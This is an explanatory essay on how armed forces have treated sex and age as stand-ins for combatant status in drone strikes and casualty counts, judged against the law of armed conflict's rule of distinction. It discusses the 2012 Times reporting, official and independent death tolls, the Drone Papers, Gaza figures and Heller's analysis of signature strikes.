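# Sex, age and behaviour as stand-ins for combatant status: drone strikes, AI targeting and the rule of distinction

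## What is a "military-aged male", and what does the rule of distinction require?

The law of armed conflict is the body of treaties and custom that limits what warring parties may do to people and property. Its central rule on attacks, distinction, requires the parties to tell civilians from fighters and to attack only fighters and military objectives. A fighter here means anyone the enemy may lawfully attack, whether a soldier, an armed group member with a combat role, or a civilian who is taking a direct part in the fighting at the time.

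"Military-aged male", or MAM, is a label that armed forces, especially those of the United States, use for boys and men who look old enough to fight. It has no legal standing and no fixed age limits. In many recent wars, regular armies have fought opponents who wear ordinary clothes. With no uniform to go by, soldiers, drone crews and analysts have sometimes treated a person's sex and apparent age as a sign that he is an enemy. Sex and age then serve as demographic proxies, traits used in place of evidence about what a person does.

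### Who counts as a civilian

The fullest statement of the rule is in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish "at all times" between the civilian population and combatants. Article 51 prohibits attacks directed at civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

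Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who is neither a member of a party's armed forces (including militias and resistance movements under its command) nor an inhabitant who spontaneously takes up arms against an invader. The definition does not depend on sex or age, so a 25-year-old farmer is a civilian on the same terms as his grandmother. Article 50 also requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, and provides that a town's population does not lose its civilian character because some fighters live there.

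Article 44 requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, and Article 37 bans killing by pretending to be a civilian. Insurgents often ignore both rules, and without uniforms to go by, armies turn to proxies. But under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations to civilians.

Krebsbach, a US Marine Corps lawyer, notes in *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) that the United States never ratified this treaty, but that the Pentagon still requires its forces to follow the rule of distinction, including in wars against armed groups. The Department of Defense recognised a duty to presume that people are protected from attack only when it revised its legal manual in 2023.

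Most of the difficulty arises in wars against armed groups, for which the treaty rules are sparse and use the word "civilian" without defining it. Negotiators in the 1970s agreed in committee to define a civilian as anyone who belonged to neither the armed forces nor an organised armed group, but they dropped the definition late on to shorten the text. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the Conventions, customary law fills much of the gap, and distinction applies in these wars as well as in wars between states. That still doesn't settle who belongs to an armed group that issues no uniforms and keeps no public roll.

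In *Targeting in International Law* (2024), Parsa calls the uniform the law's original "technology of visualisation" and argues that the categories of civilian and combatant come more from such ways of seeing than from legal norms. The claim about the categories goes too far, because Article 50 sorts people by membership, and a fighter who hides his uniform does not become a civilian. The uniform still matters in practice, because without it the attacker loses the usual means of telling who is in which category. Parsa describes how the US military tried to replace the uniform with "pattern-of-life analysis", in which analysts record people's movements, visits and meetings over time and map who is connected to whom.

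### How a person without a uniform becomes a target

A person in ordinary clothes can lose protection through conduct or through membership.

Conduct means direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) breaks it into three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
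- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The purpose of the act itself is to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and at the expense of another.

A man who lays a roadside bomb in a patrol's path for an insurgent group meets all three. He loses his protection from attack while he prepares the operation, travels to the spot, lays the bomb and travels back. He regains it afterwards, though a court may still try him for what he did.

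An enemy may attack a member of an armed group at any time, even when he is asleep. Under the ICRC's "continuous combat function" test, a person belongs to the group's fighting force only if his lasting role involves direct participation in hostilities. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight can meet this test before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not meet it and remain civilians, as do people who make or smuggle weapons outside a specific operation.

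According to the ICRC, an attacker may identify members by uniforms, signs or certain weapons, or by their repeated participation in the fighting. The identification cannot rest on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse". The ICRC does not mention sex or age at this point, but it is hard to see how they could pass a test that family ties fail. Being male, which is true of half the population, is weaker evidence of membership than having a brother in the insurgency.

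The US test is broader. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), the Pentagon's official reading of the law, anyone who belongs to a hostile armed group is open to attack whatever he is doing, on the reasoning that he shares the group's hostile intent and that the group could give him a combat role at any moment. The department accepts two kinds of membership. Formal membership can show in a rank, an oath, an identity card or a name on a list. Since groups conceal such things, the department also lists circumstantial signs:

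- acting under the group's direction or within its command structure
- entering safehouses, training camps or bases that are closed to outsiders
- using the group's clandestine routes
- travelling with members in remote places or during operations

Functional membership covers people who never formally joined but follow the group's orders, fight for it often enough, or do work like that of a state army's combat or support troops. Sex and age are not among these criteria. A person who leaves the group has the burden of showing this clearly.

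Krebsbach defends the wider test on the ground that it treats state forces and insurgent groups equally. A supply clerk in a state's army is a lawful target at any time, while the ICRC's test treats a supply clerk in an insurgent group as a civilian. Krebsbach argues that this rewards the side that hides and lets people who are effectively soldiers use the law to protect themselves from attack.

In *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group in the DoD Law of War Manual*, an essay for the legal website Just Security, Maddocks (2024), who teaches law at the US military academy at West Point, agrees that bomb-makers and weapons smugglers can be integral to a group's fighting power. But she objects to the list of signs. The Pentagon drew many of them from US court cases about whether the government could detain men at Guantanamo Bay. The law often allows a government to detain people it may not kill,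 and US courts tend to defer to the government on such matters. The signs are also less reliable where an armed group governs territory, because residents may have little choice about using its guesthouses or roads. And the parity argument can go too far, since civilian contractors who work alongside a state's army keep their protection, while people who give an armed group similar help might lose theirs.

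Maddocks is more convincing about evidence, even if Krebsbach is right about parity. The broader test counts more people as fighters, so a guess based on sex and age will be right somewhat more often, but that doesn't make sex and age signs of membership. The US list does give weight to where a person is and who they are with, and sex can affect how an analyst judges those factors without being acknowledged. An analyst who sees a known insurgent drive into the hills with a passenger may well judge the passenger differently if it is a grown son rather than a daughter.

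### Where the label comes from

Shoker's doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2018), gives the most detailed history of the label. The association between men and fighting is much older than the phrase. Shoker cites Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who classed women as civilians because of their supposed intellectual weakness. The abbreviation "MAM" was in use by the Vietnam War. Colin Powell, later the top US military officer and then secretary of state, recalled it in his memoirs. If a helicopter crew saw a peasant who looked remotely suspicious, "a possible MAM", the pilot fired in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as a sign of hostile intent and fired at him. Powell conceded that this might be brutal, but pointed out that a battalion commander he knew had been killed by sniper fire while observing MAMs from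 a helicopter.

The procedure was formally a test of behaviour, but people faced it because of their appearance, and most civilians would run from gunfire.

An official told a researcher whom Shoker quotes that during the 2004 assault on Fallujah, Iraq, US forces let women and children leave the city but turned back "military-aged men, defined as 16 to 55". The official explained that a key target might slip out with the refugees. Because the cordon kept these men in the city, an attacker could infer very little about a man's loyalties from his presence there during the battle.

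The age limits vary depending on who uses the term. Shoker's definition starts at 16 and has no upper limit, whereas the Fallujah order stopped at 55. The Pentagon eventually released the three youngest prisoners at Guantanamo, aged 13 to 15, but refused to release minors aged 16 and over. The lower limit seems to have been even looser in the drone programme. A former participant, whom Shoker calls Taylor, told her that strikes had killed boys under 16, though no official policy endorsed this. Taylor also said that not everyone in Afghanistan keeps track of their age. Shoker adds, from a separate source, that judging age from a drone's video feed is almost impossible. In practice, then, the label applies to anyone who looks like a grown man to the person watching the screen.

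Shoker's sources are mostly memoirs, official documents and a small number of anonymous interviews. They are good evidence that the label lasted for some forty years across very different wars, but weaker evidence that any written US rule made the label alone enough to justify an attack, which Shoker does not quite argue. She argues that officials left men's civilian status formally intact, because removing it would have been plainly illegal, and marked them as a risk instead. This led to closer surveillance, which raised their chance of being hit. She is more certain than the record allows that the Obama administration left military-age males out of its civilian death counts, which officials disputed.

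### Where sex and age can enter a strike

Air forces and intelligence agencies choose human targets in two main ways. A personality strike targets a specific person whose identity the attacker has established. A signature strike targets people because their observed behaviour matches a pattern linked to fighters, although the attacker does not know their names. The advocacy paper *Sex and Drone Strikes*, whose data run to August 2014, identifies three points at which maleness could substitute for evidence. A different part of the law applies to each.

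Sex can form part of the signature used to choose a target, alone or combined with other observations, and the rule of distinction then applies directly. It is hard to establish from outside whether US signatures included sex. The paper cites a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, which had identified 701 people killed by drones in Pakistan, 579 of them male. One would expect a figure like this if signatures included maleness, but also if careful strikes were made on an insurgency whose fighters are nearly all men, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

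**Judging the bystanders.** Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a proven fighter is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The result depends on who is counted as a civilian. Suppose an identified commander is in a house with four unknown men. A planner who treats the four as civilians has to weigh their deaths against the advantage of killing the commander, while one who presumes they are fighters has no civilian deaths to weigh and may even count theirs as a further gain. This judgement is the easiest of the three to overlook because the strike is still nominally a strike on a known man.

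Parsa describes an ordinary car journey in Yemen on which sex and age could not have distinguished the driver and his cousin from their passenger. In January 2013 a US drone hit a car driven by Ali al-Qawli, a 34-year-old teacher who earned extra money as a driver. It killed him and his cousin Salim Jamil, a 20-year-old student. Their passenger was allegedly the bodyguard of an alleged member of al-Qaeda. Yemen's interior ministry later cleared both cousins of any connection to him.

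**Classifying the dead.** The rules on attacks do not cover how a military labels the dead, but those labels can affect whether it keeps using a method of attack. Commanders, lawyers and legislators use casualty records to judge whether a method is effective and lawful. If those records count unknown men as fighters by default, a series of mistaken strikes will look accurate, and the records will give nobody a reason to change the method.

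Target nomination comes before any of these decisions. Someone proposes a person or object for attack, and others have yet to approve it. The practice is much older than drones. Shoker, drawing on the work of the legal scholar Janina Dill, writes that in Vietnam the Seventh Air Force nominated targets mostly from a list of 94 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had drawn up. The nominations went back to the Joint Chiefs and then to the defense secretary's civilian staff. President Johnson and his advisers made the final choice at a weekly White House lunch, with no lawyer present.

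Armed forces can now give part of that work to an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. Such systems are attractive because armed forces collect so much data. In 2009 alone, Shoker notes, the US Air Force collected about 24 years' worth of video, far more than its analysts could watch. Software can sort this material, suggest a name or location, and estimate how many civilians are near a target. If it used sex or age as a proxy for combatant status, the people who approve strikes might never know that either had contributed to the recommendation.

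## Were all men killed in drone strikes counted as combatants?

In May 2012, Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times that President Obama had accepted a way of counting civilian casualties that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants". The officials they cited said that a dead man was counted as a combatant unless explicit intelligence later proved him innocent. No written order to this effect has become public, although critics have often quoted the Times sentence as though it came from one. The evidence consists of anonymous remarks, a White House footnote, official totals and leaked military slides. It supports the narrower claim that, for at least part of the campaign, officials presumed that unidentified men who died near a target were fighters unless someone found evidence otherwise.

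### What officials said in 2012

The Times's sources defended the method as "simple logic", saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, were "probably up to no good". The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller quoted this in *Signature Strikes*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris, alongside the words of Lieutenant William Calley, whose orders led to the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Calley had demanded proof that the villagers were not Viet Cong.

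A commenter objected that assessing an attack beforehand, as military lawyers do, is different from assessing the damage afterwards. The objection is fair, since a careless way of counting the dead doesn't prove that anyone chose a victim because he was male. Another commenter pointed out that the public had, at best, an unnamed person's reading of a document it had never seen. Heller agreed, but answered that the government was keeping its criteria secret and that people could take its officials at their word until it disavowed their remarks.

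The White House pushed back only anonymously. An aide told Fox News that the article was "a wild oversimplification that lacks context" and that the argument was over "whether there are zero civilian casualties or eight". A few days later another official partly confirmed the story to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, saying it was "not wrong" that if fighting-age males were in a home where the US knew people were making bombs or planning attacks, "it's assumed that all of them are in on that effort". The official said militant groups in remote places were so paranoid that they would let only trusted people near them.

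The official's example is much narrower than the Times's "strike zone". Being in a house where people are known to be making bombs is better evidence of combatant status than being in a district where militants operate. But the official also went further than the Times, because an assumption about what men in a house are doing could affect the decision to fire as well as the later count. Gabor Rona of Human Rights First, a former legal adviser at the ICRC, told ProPublica that he had never before heard anyone suggest that being in a certain place at a certain age could make someone targetable.

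Another problem with the argument from trust is that it would cover women too. A bomb-maker is also likely to trust his wife or mother, yet the official applied the assumption only to males. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, draws on Shoker to make the same point about casualty counts, in which closeness to a target is held against men and boys but not women.

Some people in government disliked the method. One official had called it "guilt by association" and complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are," according to The Intercept (2014). The method may predate Obama. A news report from the time, now on the website of the monitoring group Airwars, said the Bush administration was understood to have devised it. Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Fox News that he knew of no change in how the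 US counted the dead, which would fit with that account.

The officials' numbers were hard to reconcile. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, claimed that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. His claim falls at the low end of the public estimates compared in *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties* (Singh, 2013). In May 2012 a senior official put civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits". But ProPublica found that in April 2011 US officials had given a figure of "about 30" for the year to August 2010 alone. Analysts may have relabelled some of those dead in the meantime, or the anonymous officials may have been careless.

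Better evidence on the CIA comes from classified assessments of 114 of its strikes, which NBC News obtained in 2013 and Zenko discusses in *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*. The agency listed about a quarter of the dead as "other militants" and acknowledged one civilian death. It therefore recorded how little it knew about many of these people but still counted them as militants.

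### What the White House denied in 2013

In May 2013 the White House published *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, a summary of its rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". The rules required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. In a footnote defining non-combatants, the White House wrote that "males of military age may be non-combatants" and that it was "not the case" that all such males near a target were deemed combatants. A report on the Airwars site called this a possible "major sea-change".

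*Sex and Drone Strikes* lists several things the footnote left unclear. The White House did not say which countries counted as areas of active hostilities, so the statement might not have covered some of the places where drones were used most. It also did not say whether the statement was about choosing targets or counting the dead. And the statement denied only that being male was enough on its own, so being male could still have been one factor among several.

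The footnote is also consistent with the Times report that the government presumed men killed near a target to be combatants unless intelligence cleared them after death. A government following that rule could truthfully deny that it deemed every man near a target a combatant. To contradict the Times, the White House needed to say how it classified a man about whom it knew nothing.

The government answered that question three years later, in July 2016, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released the first official totals. According to ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), the non-combatant figure included people for whom there was "insufficient basis for assessing that the deceased is a combatant". This is the opposite of the rule reported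 in the Times. ODNI's examples of what could show membership of an armed group included doing a soldier's work for it and giving or carrying out orders within it, but not sex or age.

However, ODNI did not explain how much evidence was a sufficient basis for counting someone as a combatant. If being in a house with bomb-makers was enough, few men's status would have remained in doubt, and the two rules would have given similar totals. ODNI wrote that its review methods had "evolved over time", but did not say whether analysts had applied the later rule retroactively to the strikes of 2009 to 2012.

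### The rival totals

ODNI counted 473 strikes from Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015. In *Questioning Obama’s Drone Deaths Data*, Zenko presumed that these included CIA and military strikes, by both drones and crewed aircraft. ODNI did not name the countries, but the Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) lists Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya as the likely ones.

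The Bureau of Investigative Journalism published its own total for the same years, which its staff compiled from news reports, leaks, court papers and field research. New America, a Washington think tank, kept a count for Pakistan with a separate "unknown" column for people when reports do not make clear who they were.

| Source | Strikes covered | All deaths | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
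| ODNI | Outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, 2009–2015 | 2,436–2,697 | 64–116 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Same | At least 2,753 | 380–801 |
| Outside groups' range, as given by ODNI | Same | Not given | More than 200 to just over 900 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 |
| New America | Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 2,366–3,702 | 245–303, plus 211–328 unknown |

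ODNI and the Bureau nearly agree on how many people died and mostly dispute who they were. The Bureau's minimum death toll is 13% higher than ODNI's, but its minimum for civilians is about six times as high. Civilians make up between 2% and 5% of the dead in ODNI's figures and about 14% in the Bureau's minimum figures. The two outside trackers also disagree with each other about Pakistan. New America lists roughly as many of the dead as "unknown" as it lists as civilians, so counting the unknowns as civilians could almost double its civilian total.

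The government and the trackers also work from different sources. ODNI argued, plausibly, that it had video, intercepted communications and informants, and so might know that a man whom outsiders counted as a civilian had belonged to an armed group. It added, also plausibly, that terrorist organisations plant false stories in the local press.

But counts based on press reports can also understate civilian deaths. The Columbia Law School Human Rights Institute examined the trackers' data for Pakistan in 2011 and found that the underlying news stories often relied on anonymous Pakistani officials and had no standard definition of "militant". If those officials were guessing from sex and age, the trackers' civilian figures are too low because they rely on those guesses. Two years after the Times report, The Intercept complained that news outlets were still calling unidentified victims militants.

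Some well-known incidents seem to be missing from the official count. A response on the Airwars site named two: a CIA strike on a tribal meeting in Pakistan in 2011, which killed at least 35 civilians, and a cruise missile strike in Yemen in 2009, which killed 41, including 22 children. It argued that these two strikes alone killed more civilians than the government admitted in total. Their combined toll of 76 is above ODNI's minimum of 64 but below its maximum of 116, so the claim holds only against the minimum. The two strikes are still awkward for ODNI, because if its maximum includes them, it leaves at most 40 civilian deaths for the other 471 strikes.

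Outsiders cannot check this because ODNI published no list of strikes. The ACLU made this complaint in *President Obama’s New, Long-Promised Drone 'Transparency' Is Not Nearly Enough*. It thought the government's explanation amounted to "trust us" and wanted public accounts of individual strikes, such as one in 2013 that reportedly killed 12 members of a wedding party in Yemen.

ODNI's total and the outside estimates ODNI compared it with all excluded Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, so geography explains less of the gap than it may appear to. The exclusion does make it misleading to compare the official total with a worldwide count of drone deaths. It also means that the total doesn't cover Afghanistan, where the evidence for a default label is strongest.

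The gap between the government's count and those of outside groups closed for 2016. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) covers 53 strikes. Just Security reported that the government counted 431 to 441 combatants and one non-combatant killed, and that the government found no discrepancy with credible reports from outside groups. In 2019, President Trump revoked the requirement to publish these summaries.

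### What the names of the dead can show

The Bureau also tried to identify individual victims. Its list of names from Pakistan has 701 people, 579 of them male, but the list is weak evidence even of the sex of those killed.

According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Naming the Dead project records the names of over 700 killed* (2014), the project had named fewer than one in three of the 2,342 people reportedly killed in strikes. Its methodology says that journalists knew many of the others only by their relatives, tribe or nationality. Women may well be over-represented among these unnamed people, identified only as somebody's wife or mother. When the project began, only two of its roughly 550 names were women's, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

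The names are more useful for testing the assumption that a man killed in a strike was probably a militant. Dawn reported that the first list had 255 alleged militants and 295 civilians, including 95 children. Excluding the children and the two women leaves about 198 men whom reports described as civilians. If all the alleged militants were men, more than four in ten of the named men were described as civilians.

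The sample is far from random, and a report that a man was a civilian doesn't prove he was one. But counting every man on that list as a fighter would have contradicted the available reports in about 198 cases. The Bureau also found that only one in 25 of the dead in Pakistan could be identified as a member of al-Qaeda, openDemocracy reported. The rest were not necessarily civilians, since many may have belonged to the Taliban or other armed groups.

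### "Enemy killed in action"

The most detailed evidence of a default combatant label comes from Afghanistan. In October 2015 The Intercept published the Drone Papers, a set of classified slides from an anonymous source who had worked on the kinds of operations they describe. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* covers the slides on Operation Haymaker, in which US special operations forces hunted al-Qaeda and Taliban members in the north-east of the country.

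Over five months in 2012, 27 Haymaker airstrikes killed 155 people. The military recorded all 155 as EKIA, "enemy killed in action". Only 19 people were "jackpots", the intended targets. It is unclear from the slide whether the 155 include the 19, but if they do, 136 of the dead, or 88%, were not the intended targets. Over the same five months, 27 ground raids killed two people and captured 61. Over 14 months, the airstrikes killed 219 people, with about 35 jackpots. (The article gives 35 once as a maximum and once as a minimum.)

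The military calculated its success rate by dividing jackpots by missions, which gave 70% for the airstrikes. A strike that killed its target and seven other people therefore counted the same as one that killed the target alone.

The source said that unless evidence proved a dead person was not a military-aged male or not an enemy fighter, "there is no question": "They label them EKIA." In The Intercept's overview of the papers, he called the practice "insane" and said the CIA and the military's special operations command were comfortable with it.

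In November 2012 a drone killed a man whom analysts took to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. One slide records him as an enemy killed in action, though his identity had not yet been confirmed. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in an operation the day before. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike or the drone had killed somebody else.

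The slides are good evidence for the label and the numbers, but the only evidence for the rule behind the label is the source's statement. The Pentagon, the White House and Special Operations Command all declined to comment. Some people killed beside a Taliban commander may be his bodyguards rather than civilians, and The Intercept concedes that the documents reveal little about whether the deaths were legitimate. Neither the 2013 footnote nor the 2016 totals covered Haymaker, because Afghanistan was an area of active hostilities. The documents corroborate the Times's account of how US officials thought, but they do not show that the CIA counted deaths the same way in Pakistan.

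Drone strikes outside Afghanistan also killed many more people than they targeted. Reprieve, a British legal charity, found that repeated attempts to kill 41 people had killed 1,147, including 150 children.

The Haymaker figures can be used to illustrate how a default label affects the reported civilian share. Suppose the 155 dead include the 19 targets, and half of the other 136, or 68 people, were civilians. The true civilian share is then 44%. If the military labels every unidentified person an enemy, it reports 0%. If it then investigates and clears one in ten of the civilians, it relabels about seven people and reports about 5%. If it instead labels everyone it cannot identify a civilian, it reports 88%, twice the true share.

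An official who reads "5%" cannot tell whether only seven civilians died or whether investigators could establish only that seven of the dead were civilians. Under this kind of default, the reported share depends on how thoroughly investigators check who was killed, so if a military stops checking, its figures will show no civilian deaths.

### Boats, Yemen and fewer investigators

The Pentagon still has to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties. It delivered the report for 2025 in August 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to two unnamed government officials cited in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), the Pentagon reported that it had killed no civilians in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which the administration says were carrying drugs. Turse, a reporter for The Intercept, writes that those strikes killed more than 120 people in 2025,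 all of them civilians in his view, and more than 220 in total by August 2026.

The administration says that the dead were "narcoterrorists", and in 2025 it told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Turse writes that it has produced no evidence for the label. He adds that a senior officer told a classified briefing that some of the people killed in the first strike, on 2 September 2025, may have been victims of human trafficking. One of his two sources called the report a joke, and the other called it a "total whitewash" and said that the boat claims had "absolutely no credibility".

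If being aboard is enough to make someone a narcoterrorist, no investigation of a strike can find a civilian, and the count of civilian deaths will always be zero. Nothing in Turse's account suggests that sex or age played a part. Presence on a boat determines how people are classified, as presence in a strike zone did in 2012, but without the reported exception for people cleared by intelligence. Whether the strikes are lawful is a separate question.

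The same Pentagon report does acknowledge civilian deaths elsewhere. It lists 153 civilians killed in the air and naval campaign against Yemen's Houthis in the spring of 2025, including 68 in one attack on a migrant detention centre. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238. The official figure is about two-thirds of that, so the gap between official and independent counts was much smaller than in 2016. Fifteen attacks were still under review.

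Fewer people are now available to do such reviews. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, uses another unreleased Pentagon document to report that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to reduce civilian harm, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. The center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

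Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents, including a February 2026 US attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's harm assessments until the Pentagon pushed him out, believes the centre survives mainly so the Pentagon can claim to follow the law.

An AI assistant might help nine people get through more files, but it cannot interview a witness. If its makers train it on old casualty records, it will learn whatever defaults were used to compile them.

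### Who were the dead in Gaza?

There has been a similar argument about the war in Gaza, with much larger numbers. Gaza's health ministry publishes the names, ages and sex of the dead but does not record who was a fighter. Israel has given its own totals for fighters, and in May 2024 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put the dead at about 14,000 fighters and 16,000 civilians, which would make fighters 47% of the total.

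In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence database listed 8,900 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. The Gaza health ministry's death toll was then about 53,000, so those listed made up 17% of the dead. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect.

The 17% figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the list probably misses some fighters whom intelligence officers had never identified. However, the ministry's total was also incomplete, and a fuller total would lower the percentage. An intelligence source told the reporters that soldiers in the field had routinely reported the dead as militants without checking. This is another example of the EKIA default, and comparing such claims with a list of names is one of the few ways to detect it.

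Others have tried to infer the number of fighters from the sex and age of the dead. In 2025 Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, pointed out that about 72% of the dead aged 13 to 55 on the ministry's list were male, and argued that this matched the profile of Hamas's fighters. The argument has some merit, because bombs falling at random would kill roughly as many women as men. Dead fighters must account for part of the large surplus of men.

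The records also put a rough upper limit on the share of the dead who were fighters. A Lancet study published in January 2025 by Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues found that women, children and people aged 65 or over made up 59% of the deaths up to June 2024 for which age and sex were known. Men aged 18 to 64 made up the other 41%. Even if all those men had been fighters, the share would have been below Netanyahu's 47%, unless many fighters were under 18 or were missing from the records.

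To turn the upper limit on the number of fighters killed into an estimate, one has to assume how often civilian men die compared with women. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people are killed, of whom 3,000 are children, 2,000 are women and 5,000 are men. If civilian men face the same risk as women, about 2,000 of the men were civilians and 3,000, or 30% of all the dead, were fighters. The number of fighters falls to 2,000 if civilian men face one and a half times the risk, to 1,000 at twice the risk, and to zero at two and a half times.

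Men are likely to face a higher risk because they more often go out for food, dig through rubble, drive ambulances or stay behind to guard a house. They may also die more often because soldiers take them for fighters. If so, the method is circular, because each civilian man whom a soldier shoots on that assumption adds to the surplus of dead men, which is then used as evidence that the men were fighters.

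## Which patterns of behaviour can lawfully mark an unidentified person as a target?

An attacker does not need to know a target's name. Soldiers in a conventional battle identify enemy fighters by their uniforms, while the attacker in a signature strike relies on a pattern of behaviour. The strike's legality therefore depends on what the pattern is and how sure the attacker can be that a person fits it. The US government has kept its signatures secret, which makes them hard for outsiders to judge. Heller (2013) tried to judge them in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, when scholars had paid the subject almost no attention, and estimated that the United States was using at least 14.

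### Heller's two tests

For Heller, a signature strike is lawful only if it meets two conditions. The pattern of behaviour must be one that legally makes a person who fits it open to attack, and the attacker must have known enough to conclude that the person targeted fitted it.

A signature can pass the legal test but fail the evidentiary one, or the reverse. Planning an attack passes the legal test because it is direct participation in hostilities, but a camera cannot detect it, so the attacker will probably need an informant or an intercepted call. A drone crew can often see that somebody is a man, but that has no legal significance.

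Connolly (2019), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Targeted Killing, American Exceptionalism, and Kriegsraison*, sets out how Heller sorted the signatures under the legal test.

| Reported signature | Passes the legal test? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Always | This is direct participation in hostilities |
| Transporting weapons; handling explosives | Always | Weapons, explosives and the vehicles that carry them are military objectives |
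| An al-Qaeda compound; an al-Qaeda training camp | Always | The place is a military objective |
| Running a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda | Sometimes | A trainee outside a camp may be only a reservist |
| Groups of armed men travelling towards a conflict | Sometimes | They must be going there for a specific hostile purpose |
| Facilitating terrorist activity | Sometimes | Guiding fighters or bringing them ammunition in combat is enough; funding or feeding them is not |
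| Rest areas | Sometimes | A barracks passes, but a family house that occasionally lodges fighters does not |
| Military-aged males in an area of known terrorist activity | Never | This shows neither membership nor participation |
| Consorting with known militants | Never | Sympathisers and collaborators keep their protection |
| Armed men in trucks in territory that al-Qaeda controls | Never | Carrying a weapon does not make someone a fighter |
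| A "suspicious" compound in such territory | Never | Suspicion does not establish military use |

Even for a pattern marked "always" in the table, the attacker needs evidence that the pattern is present. In a 2013 lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller added that an enemy may attack a mainly civilian compound only while somebody is using it for military purposes.

Several of the patterns Heller accepts make an object, rather than a person, the lawful target. A truck full of weapons is a military objective, so an attacker may destroy it, and Heller treats the deaths of the people inside as permissible collateral damage. Connolly objects that, under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian who moves weapons outside a specific operation keeps his protection from attack.

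She is right about the driver, but that doesn't protect the truck from attack. If the driver is a civilian, the attacker must weigh his death under the rule of proportionality, and may not follow him home after he has parked and kill him there.

Bomb-makers are a harder case. Connolly notes that the experts the ICRC consulted agreed that ammunition factory workers do not participate directly in hostilities. But some thought an enemy could lawfully attack a bomb-maker as a member of an armed group if he gave the group a military capacity it could not otherwise get.

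Lawyers also disagree about trainees. To target a trainee away from the camp, Heller would require evidence that he is preparing for a specific operation or has fought before. Connolly describes a 2016 exchange about Islamic State camps that prepared recruits for attacks in Europe. Elvina Pothelet argued that recruits training for suicide missions were unlikely to have a continuous combat function, and that training was not itself direct participation. Charles Dunlap replied that no state practice supports treating trainees differently according to their future missions. So even if lawyers knew exactly what a person was doing, they might not agree on whether an enemy could lawfully attack him.

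All of this assumes an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs killing, and Heller concludes that it would prohibit most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits. The United States has argued that its right of self-defence justifies the strikes. Heller answers that self-defence can excuse intruding into another state's territory, but does not settle whether the attacker may kill a particular person there.

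When Heller announced the article in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), one reader doubted his view that a single accidental civilian death would make a strike unlawful under human rights law, since police officers sometimes kill bystanders by honest mistake. Another, Robert Clarke, asked about the people who had started the programme. He cited a trial of German commanders after the Second World War, in which the evidence against one defendant included that he had set spurious criteria for when to kill captured commandos. Heller had thought the drone operator an unlikely defendant, and Clarke's example suggests that the person who writes a bad signature may be more to blame than the person who applies it.

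### Why four signatures always fail

Heller says the military-aged male signature is unlawful, "not simply brutal". It relies on a person's sex, age and location, none of which is evidence that he belongs to an armed group or is taking part in the fighting. Thousands of men can be farming or teaching in a district full of insurgents. In his lecture, Heller called the category an unfortunate remnant of the Vietnam War.

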